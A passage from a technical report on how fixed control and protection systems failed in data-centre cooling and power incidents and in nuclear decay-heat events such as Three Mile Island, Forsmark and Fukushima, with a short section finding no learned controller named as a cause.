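| Aurora, 2025 | People: towers drained incorrectly | Fixed logic: critical functions reportedly not automated |
| Brookhaven, 2025 | Shared dependency: one UPS affected all chillers and pumps | Not established |
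| Northern Virginia, 2026 | Not published | Not published |
| Portsmouth, 2026 | Possibly capacity: record heat | Not established |

Others would classify these failures differently. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classes Aurora as a mechanical and thermal single-point failure, which accurately describes the chillers' eventual failure but omits the draining mistake that led to it. Uptime avoids this problem by treating human error as a contributing factor and never as the primary cause. In its 2026 resiliency survey, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, and 59% named staff not following procedures, the most common form. These figures cover IT outages of all kinds. They also depend on how far back respondents trace the cause, since even the Tokyo bug was written by a person. The table counts people as a cause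 only if their actions on site, or a shortage of staff there, affected the outcome.

Portsmouth is the only site where lack of capacity is the suspected main cause, and even there it is uncertain. Sydney had two standby chillers and Aurora reportedly had two spare units, yet both sites overheated. An operator with a fixed budget would probably gain more from finding out which dependencies its existing machines share than from buying another chiller. It could do this by listing every controller, network, power supply and door that each fallback needs to work. In Tokyo, such a list would have shown that the maximum-cooling default and the purge mode depended on the same PLCs.

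The sample is small and biased towards large failures, because cooling problems that a fallback handled correctly rarely reach the press. Tokyo is a partial exception, since the maximum-cooling default worked in most of the building. The incident would probably not have been reported if the default had worked everywhere.

### Whether a learned controller caused any of them

None of these accounts names a learned controller as a cause. The nearest candidate is the system Amazon used to "control and optimize" its cooling in Tokyo, but Amazon blamed a bug in a supplier's control logic and did not mention a trained model.

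This is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because few sites seem to use them. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 31% of operators would allow a well-trained AI system to adjust settings such as cooling targets within fixed ranges, but only 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. The survey asked what operators would permit, and actual use is probably much lower. It also found that few organisations have experience with AI built for data centres, and that those that do are slow to share their results for fear of losing a competitive advantage.

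There are too few cases for the absence of learned controllers to show much about their safety. Five of the seven cases have at least a partial public explanation. For a rough calculation, suppose that learned controllers run the cooling at 2% of sites, an invented figure. If these sites fail as often as any others, the chance that none of the five cases would involve a learned controller is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If they fail five times as often, they account for 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98), or about 9%, of all failures, and the chance of finding none among five cases is still about 62%.

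The same caution applies to fixed control. Almost every site relies on it, so it will be present in almost every failure whether or not it is worse than a learned alternative.

A learned controller could also contribute to a failure without appearing in the operator's report. If it had been running the coolant close to its limit to save energy when a pump stopped, the operator would probably report only a pump failure. To find the controller's role, an investigator would need a record of the coolant targets before the pump stopped and of what set them.

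## How fixed protection works in the power supply, and how it has failed

The power supply causes more outages than cooling does, and almost all of its protection is fixed. This protection has to disconnect faulty equipment within a fraction of a second while keeping everything else powered. In several of the failures described here, each device followed its settings, but the settings worked badly together.

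### The first minute after the grid voltage drops

Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, or "per unit", so 0.8 per unit is 80% of normal. The table shows what happens during a grid failure at a site with battery UPS units and diesel generators. The times are typical and vary between sites.

| Time after the drop | Step | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 ms | Detection | Voltage is outside a set band, often 0.9 to 1.1 per unit |
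| Under 20 ms | UPS takeover | The battery supplies the load while the voltage stays outside the band |
| Under 100 ms | Isolation | A switch or breaker between the UPS and the grid opens |
| 1–5 s | Generator start | A timer runs out and the voltage is still low |
| 10–20 s | Synchronisation | Generators connect to each other only when their voltages match |
| 10–60 s | Transfer | The load moves to the generators in blocks |
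| Minutes to hours | Return | The grid has been healthy for a set time, or a person resets the switch |

When the grid fails, capacitors in a server's power supply keep it running for roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds, so the UPS has to take over within that time. A battery UPS converts alternating current to direct current and back again, with the battery connected in between, so its output need not change when the grid fails. Many units also have an "eco" mode that saves energy by passing grid power straight through. In that mode the unit has to detect the drop in grid voltage and switch to battery power, which takes a few milliseconds. A UPS's own protection can also shut it down, as happened at the Swedish nuclear plant Forsmark in 2006 after a voltage surge.

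The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the US grid. NERC's *Incident Review*, a study of a 2024 disturbance, describes three common designs of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Central battery units supply 2–5 MW each, and small units in the racks supply 3–4 kW. A diesel rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects the generator to a diesel engine. Battery units usually return the load to the grid automatically soon after the voltage recovers, but rotary units usually need someone to do it by hand.

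The start timer exists because most voltage drops last well under a second, and starting every engine for each one would cause needless wear. Once the engines are running, their voltages have to rise and fall in step before they share a bus. If two sources have the same voltage V but differ in phase by an angle δ, the voltage between them is

2V × sin(δ/2).

If two supplies of equal voltage V are 10° out of phase, the voltage between them is 0.17V, which generators can tolerate. At 180° it is 2V, and closing the breaker between them can produce a current larger than that of a short circuit and damage the engine's shaft. A synchronising relay therefore keeps the breaker from closing until the voltages nearly match. If the two frequencies differ by 0.1 Hz, the phase difference changes by 36° a second, so it stays within 10° of zero for only about half a second at a time.

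A site with no UPS for its GPUs, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta, has no such sequence for them. The GPUs stop if the drop lasts longer than the energy stored in their power supplies can keep them running.

### Why the nearest breaker opens first

An overcurrent relay measures the current in a cable and sends its breaker a trip signal if the current stays too high for too long. It starts timing at a set value, the pickup current. Motors and transformers draw brief surges when they start, so the relay waits longer for a small excess than for a large one. The standard inverse curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the waiting time in seconds:

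t = M × 0.14 / [(I / Iₚ)^0.02 − 1]

Here I is the measured current, Iₚ is the pickup current and M is the time multiplier, which an engineer chooses. For a current of ten times pickup and a multiplier of 0.1, the power term is 10^0.02 = 1.0471, so

t = 0.1 × 0.14 / 0.0471 ≈ 0.30 s.

At twice the pickup current the same relay waits 1.0 second, and at 1.1 times it waits about 7 seconds.

Engineers choose the settings so that the breaker closest to a fault opens first. Suppose a short circuit in one row of racks draws 4,000 A. The row's relay has a pickup of 400 A and a multiplier of 0.1, so it trips after 0.30 seconds. The relay for the whole hall, one level up, measures the same current but has a pickup of 800 A and a multiplier of 0.15, so it would trip after 0.64 seconds. The 0.34-second gap gives the row's breaker time to open and the hall's relay time to reset, so the other rows keep running.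 If someone lowered the hall relay's multiplier to 0.05, it would trip after 0.21 seconds, before the row's relay, and black out every row.

This grading makes the protection slowest near the source, where fault currents are largest. With four levels and a gap of 0.34 seconds between them, an electric arc inside the switchgear would burn for more than a second before the top breaker tripped. A differential relay avoids the delay by comparing the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. In a healthy bus the two are equal. If 5,000 A enters and only 1,000 A leaves, the rest is flowing into a fault inside the bus, and the relay can trip at once without waiting for any other device. It does not respond to faults elsewhere, so the overcurrent relays remain as a backup. Its sensors can give unequal readings during a severe fault outside the bus, so the relay needs a larger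 difference to trip when the total current is high.

A relay can trip more slowly on backup power. The grid can supply ten times the normal current into a short circuit, but the electronics in a UPS may supply only 1.5 times. If the relay's pickup current equals the normal current, the relay that tripped in 0.30 seconds on grid power needs 1.7 seconds on the UPS, and the voltage for everything else on that UPS may collapse in the meantime. Engineers have to check the relay settings for every source that can feed the circuit.

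### Trips that need a signal, and trips that act when it disappears

Most breakers need a signal to trip. The relay sends current to a coil, which releases a spring. If the wire to the coil breaks or the control battery is flat, the breaker stays closed, and nobody may notice until a fault occurs. The alternative is a coil that holds the breaker closed only while current flows, so a broken wire or a flat battery opens it.

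A breaker that trips on loss of signal is fail-safe against broken wires, but it also cuts the power whenever a control fuse blows. For breakers that feed computers, engineers therefore tend to use coils that need a signal to trip, and they compensate with a second coil, a second battery and a small current that continuously checks the wiring. Loss-of-signal trips suit places where a person could touch a live conductor, such as the plug of an 800 V rack.

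A generator commonly uses both methods. A relay powered by the grid drops out when the voltage disappears, and its contact starts the engine. A false start wastes only a little fuel, but connecting the generator at the wrong moment can wreck it, so the connection needs a positive signal. If the control logic fails, the engines may start but never supply the computers.

### Generators that started but did not connect

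On 7 August 2011, a 110 kV transformer belonging to the local utility failed in Dublin. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2, Amazon EBS, and Amazon RDS Service Event*, programmable logic controllers (PLCs) were supposed to synchronise Amazon's backup generators and connect them, but one PLC did not finish the task for some of the generators. Amazon believed that the PLC had stopped because it detected a large ground fault, a leakage of current to earth. All of Amazon's observations of the PLC supported this explanation, but its supplier had not yet confirmed it.

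The UPS batteries soon ran out, and almost all the virtual machines in that group of data centres lost power. Staff synchronised some generators by hand 73 minutes after the failure. Most of the network equipment still had no power, so customers could not reach many of the restored machines for almost two more hours.

Amazon planned to isolate the PLC better and to add a "cold" backup PLC in a separate environment. A backup that is switched off and electrically separate is less likely to fail from the same ground fault than one running beside the first. It still needs a reliable way to switch on, which the report does not describe.

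AWS (2012) describes a similar problem during a storm in Northern Virginia on 29 June 2012. The generators at one data centre started, but each failed to provide a stable voltage, so the switchgear did not transfer the load to them. The UPS units powered the servers until the grid returned. The grid failed again 33 minutes after the first disturbance, the generators again failed to provide a stable voltage, and servers began to lose power seven minutes later. Staff then stabilised the generators, which ran for more than 30 hours without trouble.

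The generators had passed eight hours of load tests at commissioning, a test with the entire data centre seven weeks before the storm, and weekly tests. They were all of the same brand and about the same age, which makes a common cause likely, though AWS did not identify one. As an interim fix, AWS gave the generators more time to stabilise and widened the range of power quality that the switchgear would accept. The old setting protected the computers from imperfect power but ultimately left them with no power at all. Accepting a wider range is sensible where that is the alternative.

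### A flywheel that drained into the grid

An unusually long voltage sag, rather than a complete loss of grid power, caused Amazon's rotary UPS units in Sydney to fail on 5 June 2016, local time. Severe weather had caused the sag by disabling a substation. The breakers between the UPS units and the grid were supposed to open so that the flywheels supplied only the data centre. AWS reports that the breakers did not open quickly enough, and the flywheels' energy drained into the weakened grid. The UPS units shut down, and although the diesel engines had started, they could not be connected to the racks.

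A breaker may have very little time to disconnect the grid. Suppose a flywheel stores 20 MJ, enough to carry a 2 MW load for ten seconds. If the grid draws another 8 MW from it, the energy lasts two seconds. A breaker that opens promptly when the voltage is zero may take longer than that when the voltage is 70% of normal, because it has to be set to ignore harmless dips.

Every server had two independent power paths, each with its own UPS and generator, but many servers lost both because the voltage sag affected the same type of breaker in each path. Technicians had to inspect the UPS units before reconnecting them, and power returned after 81 minutes. Amazon added more breakers to disconnect from a weakened grid faster. Extra breakers help if one is slow, but they could all be slow if they follow the same rule, so the settings need to change as well.

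### When many sites follow the same rule

On 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia switched about 1,500 MW of load from the grid to backup power within a minute and a half. NERC found that no utility equipment had disconnected any of it.

The disturbance began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Breakers at each end of the line opened and then tried to reconnect it, because most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, with the voltage at 0.25 to 0.40 per unit.

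Many of the data centres counted voltage dips and, typically after three in one minute, switched to backup power until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours. By then the voltage had been low for a total of only 0.17 seconds. If the rule had counted dips over ten seconds instead of a minute, it would not have triggered, since no ten-second period contained more than two.

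The rule is reasonable for a single site, because repeated dips suggest that a longer outage may follow and each dip uses some of the battery. The computers kept running, so the owner had no reason to regard the transfer as a failure. The problem arose because the sites acted together. Suppose each of fifty 30 MW sites leaves the grid in one fault out of ten. The average loss is 150 MW per fault whether or not the sites act independently, but independent sites would practically never all leave at once. If they share a setting and the same fault reaches all of them, one fault in ten removes 1,500 MW.

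Losing load raises the grid's frequency because the generators are suddenly producing too much power. It also raises the voltage because less current flows through the lines. In 2024, the frequency peaked at only 60.047 Hz and the voltage at 1.07 per unit. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitors.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, reports that 2,970 MW of data-centre load left the grid after a single line fault. The voltage then rose, causing a second wave of 1,099 MW to leave. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of its demand. This is less than the sum of the two waves, possibly because some load had returned by then. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid had no serious reliability problems, but the second wave shows how one group's protection can trigger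 another's.

In the POWER Magazine opinion article *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer who designs such systems, attributes the problem to reference designs that companies copy from campus to campus. Savalia points out that protection engineers routinely coordinate breakers within a building, but no one has coordinated the sites' settings with the utility's reconnection attempts. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, compares the situation to the North American blackout of 2003, when generators disconnected because of settings that each made sense on their own.

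The 2024 case is evidence both for and against fixed rules. Investigators could identify the rule, state it in one sentence and propose a different number. But the simple, well-understood rule still caused a failure that nobody had planned for, because planners had looked at each site separately and did not know the sites' settings.

### Power swings from AI training

AI training can disturb the grid even without a fault, because thousands of chips switch between computing and exchanging data at the same time. NERC warned in a 2025 alert that rapid load swings in normal operation can affect the grid's frequency, voltage and stability. NERC has also observed large oscillations that develop within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.

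The synchronisation matters more than the number of chips. Suppose each of the 110,592 GPUs at NVIDIA's example site alternates between two power levels 0.5 kW apart. If they all switch together, the site's load swings by 55 MW. If each switched at random, the typical deviation from the average would be 0.25 kW × √110,592 ≈ 83 kW, which would barely affect the grid.

Swings of around one cycle a second or less can reinforce natural oscillations between distant parts of the grid. Faster swings can twist the shafts of nearby turbines. Swings can also disturb the site's own equipment, particularly when it is running on generators, whose engines have much less inertia than the whole grid. They usually don't trip overcurrent relays. With the settings in the earlier example, the relay needs 7 seconds to trip at 1.1 times the pickup current, so a one-second peak at that level won't trip it on its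 own. But some relays reset slowly, so the effect of repeated peaks can add up and trip them.

Capacitors and batteries are the main hardware remedies. If the chips spend one second at the higher level and one second at the lower, smoothing the swing completely takes 0.25 kW × 1 s = 250 J for each chip, which capacitors in the rack can store. A crash of the whole job is much harder to smooth. If each chip's power falls by 1 kW and the site has to reduce its demand evenly over a minute, a battery, or resistors that turn the energy into heat, must absorb 30 kJ per chip, or about 0.9 MWh for the site.

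Software can reduce the swings at the source. A training program can fill its pauses with useless calculations, and a scheduler can start jobs at different times. Filler work costs little to install but wastes energy. If the pauses take up a fifth of the time, filling them at the example site would use an average of 11 MW, and the cooling system would have to remove the extra heat. Limits on each chip's power, and on how fast that power can change, fall between hardware and software, because the chip's own fixed program enforces them independently of the training job. Microsoft describes combining filler work, power limits in the GPUs and on-site energy storage.

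A crash also stops any filler work that runs inside the job, just when the load falls furthest. Software can therefore handle routine swings, but protection against a sudden stop has to be in the chips' firmware, the power supplies or a battery whose controls do not depend on the job. A learned scheduler that staggers jobs across the site can likewise handle routine swings, but it cannot replace that protection.

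### Ride-through rules for large loads

Grid operators are now setting rules for how long a data centre must stay connected during a disturbance. In these rules, "ride-through" means staying connected to the grid, not how long the site's equipment can last without power or cooling.

Texas was first, with a rule that its grid operator, ERCOT, proposed and its utility commission approved on 9 July 2026. The rule, included in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), took effect on 1 August and applies to what ERCOT calls large computational loads.

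| Voltage at the connection, per unit | Minimum ride-through |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 s |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | Unlimited |
| 0.80 to below 0.90 | 2 s |
| 0.50 to below 0.80 | 0.5 s |
| 0.35 to below 0.50 | 0.25 s |
| Below 0.35 | 0.15 s |

A site must also stay connected indefinitely at frequencies from 58.8 to 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds somewhat outside that range. It may reduce its demand during a deep voltage dip, but must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering, or generally within half a second if it moved its load to a UPS. A battery UPS can be designed to meet the half-second limit, but a rotary UPS that needs a technician to return the load to the grid cannot meet it.

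The Texas rule would have required sites to ride through all six dips in the 2024 event, because each was short enough. The rule also bans schemes that disconnect a site from the grid only because of the number of dips. Where equipment limits make such a scheme unavoidable, the site has to withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would just cover the 2024 sequence. ESIG lists a weaker requirement from the transmission company ATC, which is to withstand three events in ten seconds. A site that disconnects at the fourth dip in a minute could meet that requirement and would still have disconnected in 2024.

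The Texas rule exempts sites that were operating by 14 November 2025, and many that had signed contracts by then, unless they later make certain modifications. Industrial customers argued that ERCOT had no authority over them and asked for guidance instead of requirements. A site that fails to ride through faces no immediate penalty, according to Utility Dive, but must find and correct the cause. ERCOT can disconnect a site that poses an imminent risk.

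PJM (2026) proposed its own voltage and frequency requirements on 16 November for sites of 50 MW or more. They would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have one year to comply. Including existing sites matters because PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load, and an exemption like the one in Texas would probably have covered most of the data centres that left the grid in July.

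National rules are less advanced. NERC's May alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), asks grid companies to collect data centres' UPS and protection settings and to help customers stay connected as long as their equipment allows. It also recommends tests at 10% above and below normal voltage with the computers running. Grid companies had to report their progress, but the actions are voluntary.

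In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made part of this work compulsory for NERC. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires NERC to submit its first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The August drafts described in Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026) cover modelling data, communication with grid operators, fault recorders and a process for coordinating protection settings, but do not set a minimum ride-through time.

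The standards passed their final ballot in October and would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). A separate ride-through standard is due to follow in 2027. A draft NERC paper recommends the Texas rule as the starting point, according to Henry in *Large Load Risk*.

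Other regions that copy the Texas rule will also copy its treatment of cooling. When the voltage falls below 0.35 per unit, the rule lets cooling equipment trip, as chillers often do in a sag, but the computers must still return to 90% of their earlier demand within two seconds. A chip whose coolant has stopped may throttle after three or four seconds, and the site's load would then fall a second time. To protect its chips, a liquid-cooled site needs either its coolant pumps on a UPS or an interlock that keeps the chips at low power until the coolant is flowing again, though the interlock could make the site miss the two-second limit.

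## Failures of decay-heat removal at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have the longest documented record of cooling that must stay on. When a plant has failed to remove its decay heat, investigators have usually published what each valve, pump and relay did. Most of the controls involved were fixed, like those that protect a data centre.

AI companies also have a direct interest as customers. By 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed contracts for nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 and agreed to restart.

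### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost its main feedwater, which carries heat away through the steam generators. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, as designed, and the reactor shut down within seconds, which left only decay heat. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the valve failed to close when the pressure fell, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it.

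The President's Commission found that a light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed. The plant had added this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. Operators thought the valve was closed. A misleading water-level reading also made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve in the same pipe, and about half the core melted.

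Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the staff had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause, because the staff's training and instruments had made the mistake likely. A switch on the valve's stem would have shown its real position. That switch can also stick, so a second kind of evidence is useful, such as the temperature of the pipe downstream of the valve. At Three Mile Island that pipe was hot, but the staff were used to high readings because the valve had been leaking for some time.

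### Davis-Besse: buttons that shut off the backup water

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at 90% power on 9 June 1985. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 85-50* (1985), staff were controlling one of the two main feedwater pumps manually because of trouble with the automatic control. A control fault then stopped the other pump, and the reactor tripped.

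A separate auxiliary feedwater system should have taken over. *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* records that an operator tried to start it by hand but pushed the wrong buttons, which were meant for a broken steam pipe. When a steam pipe breaks, feeding water to the damaged steam generator would cool the reactor too fast, so the protection system closes that generator's feedwater valves. The operator pressed the buttons for both generators, and the system cut both off from the auxiliary water.

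Staff soon noticed the mistake and reset the system, but the valves did not reopen, and both auxiliary pumps had tripped for running too fast. The NRC's *Issue 122* treats the valve failures as a common-cause failure. Both steam generators boiled dry, and the reactor's relief valve opened three times, closing slowly the third time (NRC's *Issue 125*). The investigation report, the NRC's *Loss of main and auxiliary feedwater event at the Davis-Besse Plant*, notes that the recovery included work outside the control room. Staff had to reach the equipment and operate it by hand.

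An interlock could have prevented both steam generators from being isolated at the same time. Two steam pipes rarely break together, so the interlock would have reduced protection only slightly.

### Vogtle: a diesel stopped by its own protection

At Vogtle, in Georgia, the first reactor had been shut down for about four weeks when it lost power on 20 March 1990. One of its two backup transformers and one of its two emergency diesel generators were out of service for maintenance, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25* (1990). The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power Leads to Site Area Emergency* reports that a fuel truck in the switchyard reversed into a support and caused a short circuit, which disconnected the remaining transformer.

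The remaining diesel started and then tripped. When staff reset the controls, it started again, ran for 70 seconds and tripped, and its starting logic then locked up (NRC). Fifteen minutes later, staff pressed the emergency start button on the engine's panel. This button bypasses most of the engine's trips, and the diesel kept running.

The cooling water warmed from about 32 °C to 58 °C in the 36 minutes without power. At that rate, 0.7 °C a minute, it would have boiled after roughly another hour. Workers had lowered the water level for maintenance, which left less water to absorb the heat.

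The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #45* blames a faulty sensor in the diesel engine's cooling system and reports that it had failed 69 times since 1985. The organisation campaigns on nuclear safety, but its account fits the fact that the engine ran normally once staff had bypassed the trips.

Stopping a backup generator's engine when a fault is detected protects the engine, but the reactor needs it to keep running, even if running destroys it after a few hours. Nuclear designers therefore usually keep only a few trips (automatic shutdowns) active in an emergency, mainly those for overspeed, which can destroy the engine within seconds, and for faults inside the generator. Other faults either raise an alarm without stopping the engine or stop it only if several sensors agree.

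### Forsmark and Browns Ferry: one cause, several machines

Forsmark 1, in Sweden, has four separate trains of safety equipment, each with its own UPS and diesel generator. On 25 July 2006 a short circuit in a switchyard outside the plant made the voltage sag and then surge, and two of the four UPS units shut down.

Each UPS had its battery between an input converter and an output converter. The European Nuclear Society explains that the output converter's protection tripped before the input converter's. This left the charged battery with no path to the equipment. If the input converter had tripped first, it would have blocked the surge and the battery would have carried the load. The same kind of grading mistake can make a data hall's breaker open before a row's.

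The diesels in those two trains did not take over automatically because the instruments that measured their speed were powered by the failed UPS units. The two trains were without power for about 22 minutes, until staff switched the supply by hand, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Many control-room displays had also gone dark, according to the incident report reproduced by the Laka Foundation. Cooling was more than adequate throughout, but the common-cause failure raised the incident's official severity from level 1 to level 2 on the seven-level international scale.

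Investigators disagreed about how surprising the failure was. *The Forsmark incident 25th July 2006*, by the Swedish nuclear industry's training company KSU, states that the disturbance was more severe than the plant's designers had allowed for, and that the plant had not adequately tested electrical components after replacing them in 2005. *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), an assessment by Stockholm's technical university KTH, says a UPS could reasonably be expected to handle such a fault. It also finds that the manufacturer had not fully explained why two units failed. Without that explanation, nobody could be sure how close the other two had come to failing.

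The Swedish regulator's conditions for a restart included a battery-backed network that could withstand higher voltage surges, a secure supply for the diesels, and control-room displays that would keep working during a loss of power (Nord Pool, 2006).

A shared network can make redundant machines fail together, just as a shared power supply can. On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a reactor in Alabama, stopped when their speed controllers froze, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC (2007) reports that heavy traffic on the plant's network had overwhelmed the controllers. A programmable logic controller (PLC) elsewhere on the network failed at the same time. The plant could not establish whether the PLC had caused the traffic, but its supplier thought it more likely that the traffic had made the PLC fail too.

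These pumps circulate water while the reactor is producing power and are not part of the decay-heat system, so Browns Ferry was never close to an accident like the one at Three Mile Island. The incident is still the closest nuclear parallel to Amazon's failure in Tokyo thirteen years later, when a flood of messages appears to have frozen PLCs. Browns Ferry disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting and developed a firewall to limit the traffic reaching them.

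### Fukushima Unit 1: valves that closed as designed

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. Its three running reactors shut down and the emergency diesels started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of the diesels, the switchgear and many of the batteries.

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which remove decay heat without a pump. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside a tank of cold water, condenses, and flows back to the reactor by gravity. The steam valves normally stay open, and opening a valve in the return pipe starts the flow. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A*, the tanks held enough water for about eight hours. As a rough check, Unit 1's decay heat one hour after shutdown was about 14 MW, enough to boil away 22 tonnes of water an hour. At that rate, the two tanks, which held about 100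 tonnes each, would last about nine hours.

The pipes to the condensers passed through the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. A break outside it would have released radioactive steam, so each condenser had two isolation valves inside the containment and two outside. Investigation Committee's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, the Japanese government's inquiry into the response of the plant's owner, explains the circuit that controlled them:

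1. Sensors at a bend in the pipe compared the pressure on the inside and the outside of the curve. A break would make the steam rush round the bend and increase the difference.
2. A large difference opened a circuit that normally carried current from the plant's batteries.
3. The loss of that current released a relay, which switched on the motors that closed the valves.

A dead battery also stopped the current in step 2. The designers intended this, because a detector without power can't detect a break, and closed valves are the safe state during a break.

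| Time on 11 March | What happened at Unit 1 |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake strikes and the reactor shuts down |
| 14:52 | Both condensers start automatically |
| 15:03 | Operators stop both |
| 15:17–15:34 | Operators start and stop one condenser three times |
| 15:37–15:50 | Flooding cuts off all power |
| 16:42 | A water-level gauge briefly works again and shows the level falling |
| 17:50 | Staff on their way to check the condenser tank meet high radiation and turn back |
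| 18:18 | Lamps come back on and show two valves closed; operators open them |
| 18:25 | Operators close the return valve again |
| 21:30 | Operators reopen it |

Operators stopped the condensers at 15:03. The owner, TEPCO, said they did so because the condensers were cooling the reactor faster than the permitted 55 °C an hour. The pressure had dropped from about 7 to 4.5 megapascals in roughly 11 minutes. Water boils at about 29 °C less at the lower pressure, so the reactor was cooling at nearly three times the permitted rate. Some operators told a parliamentary commission that they stopped the condensers to check for leaks. Either way, they were following normal practice and expected to be able to restart the condensers at any time.

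The International Atomic Energy Agency's timeline, *Unit 1 Sequence of Events*, shows that operators last closed the return valve three minutes before the power failed. Both condensers were already off when the power failed, so the usual short account, in which the loss of power switched off a working condenser, is slightly wrong. The loss of power then shut other valves in the same pipes and left staff unable to reopen them all.

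The closing worked only partly as designed. The detection circuit triggered it on losing power, but the motors needed power for another 20 to 30 seconds to finish closing the valves. The outer valves had battery-powered motors and the inner valves used alternating current, so the valves' final positions depended on the order in which water reached equipment in different rooms. An inspection that October found one outer valve fully closed, although nobody had commanded it to close, which is good evidence that the detection circuit had worked.

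The positions of the inner valves are less certain. The Investigation Committee concluded that they stopped partway. Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, does not settle the positions of the first condenser's inner valves in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), but estimates that the second condenser's stayed open. If so, only the two outer valves blocked the second condenser, and battery power for their motors might have restored it. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the isolation valves were almost completely closed and that the condensers did not work after the flooding.

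No one on the shift had seen the condensers operate before that day. For more than two hours, nobody at the plant or at TEPCO's headquarters suggested that the loss of power might have closed the valves. When operators looked for steam from the condensers, the building blocked their view of the vents. They closed the return valve at 18:25 because they saw little steam and feared that the tank was nearly empty. In October the tank was still about 65% full, compared with a normal level of about 80%.

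By 17:15 engineers had calculated that the water would fall to the top of the fuel within an hour. Nobody connected this result with the condenser, which staff at the emergency centre still believed was working. They were more worried about Unit 2, where the cooling was in fact running.

### Fukushima Unit 2: a pump without control power

Unit 2 had a pump driven by a steam turbine, so the reactor's decay heat supplied the energy to refill the reactor. Operators started the pump at 15:39, just before the unit lost its control power.

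TEPCO's *RCIC flow rate of Unit-2 after loss of the power supply* describes how the steam valve for the reactor core isolation cooling (RCIC) pump worked. In normal operation, an electrical signal balanced a spring and held the valve's control piston in the middle. Without the signal, the spring pushed the piston to one end, and oil pressure opened the valve fully. The turbine drove the oil pump, so the valve had oil pressure as long as the turbine turned.

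Losing control power also disabled the trip that normally stops this pump when the reactor is too full. The water level therefore rose, probably as far as the pipe that carried steam to the turbine. TEPCO's *Reactor pressure behaviors at Unit-2* argues that a mixture of steam and water then drove the turbine. This mixture carried more energy out of the reactor than steam alone would have, so the heat leaving could roughly match the decay heat.

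The actual flow is still uncertain. TEPCO's simulation reproduced the reactor's pressure with a flow of 30 cubic metres an hour, about a third of the pump's rating. But the pump drew about 1,000 tonnes from its tank in the first 11.5 hours, or 87 tonnes an hour, which is close to its rating of 95. TEPCO acknowledges the discrepancy but has not resolved it.

According to *Accident Analysis of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant Unit 2*, the pump ran for about 70 hours and delayed damage to the core. It weakened on the morning of 14 March, and the fuel melted after it stopped. Luck was a large part of why it ran so long. If operators had tried to start the pump a few minutes later, they would have had no power to do so, and a fully open steam valve could have made the turbine run fast enough to trip mechanically.

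At Unit 3 the batteries survived, so the steam-driven pump's automatic shutdown still worked. The pump stopped at 11:36 on 12 March, after running for about 20 hours, and would not restart because the latch on its steam valve kept releasing (TEPCO). TEPCO later concluded that an electrical trip triggered by high pressure in the turbine's exhaust had most likely stopped it. Such a trip needs control power, so it could not have stopped the pump at Unit 2, which had lost that power.

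### Safe against which hazard

According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a nuclear plant must always control the chain reaction, remove heat from the core and confine radioactive material. The fail-safe valves at Unit 1 served confinement at the expense of heat removal. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in that situation.

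The same conflict appears in several of the other fixed responses:

| Fixed response | Hazard it guards against | Hazard it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Condenser valves close without detector power (Fukushima Unit 1) | Radioactive steam from a broken pipe | Overheating fuel |
| Steam valve opens without control power (Fukushima Unit 2) | Overheating fuel | Turbine overspeed and an overfilled reactor |
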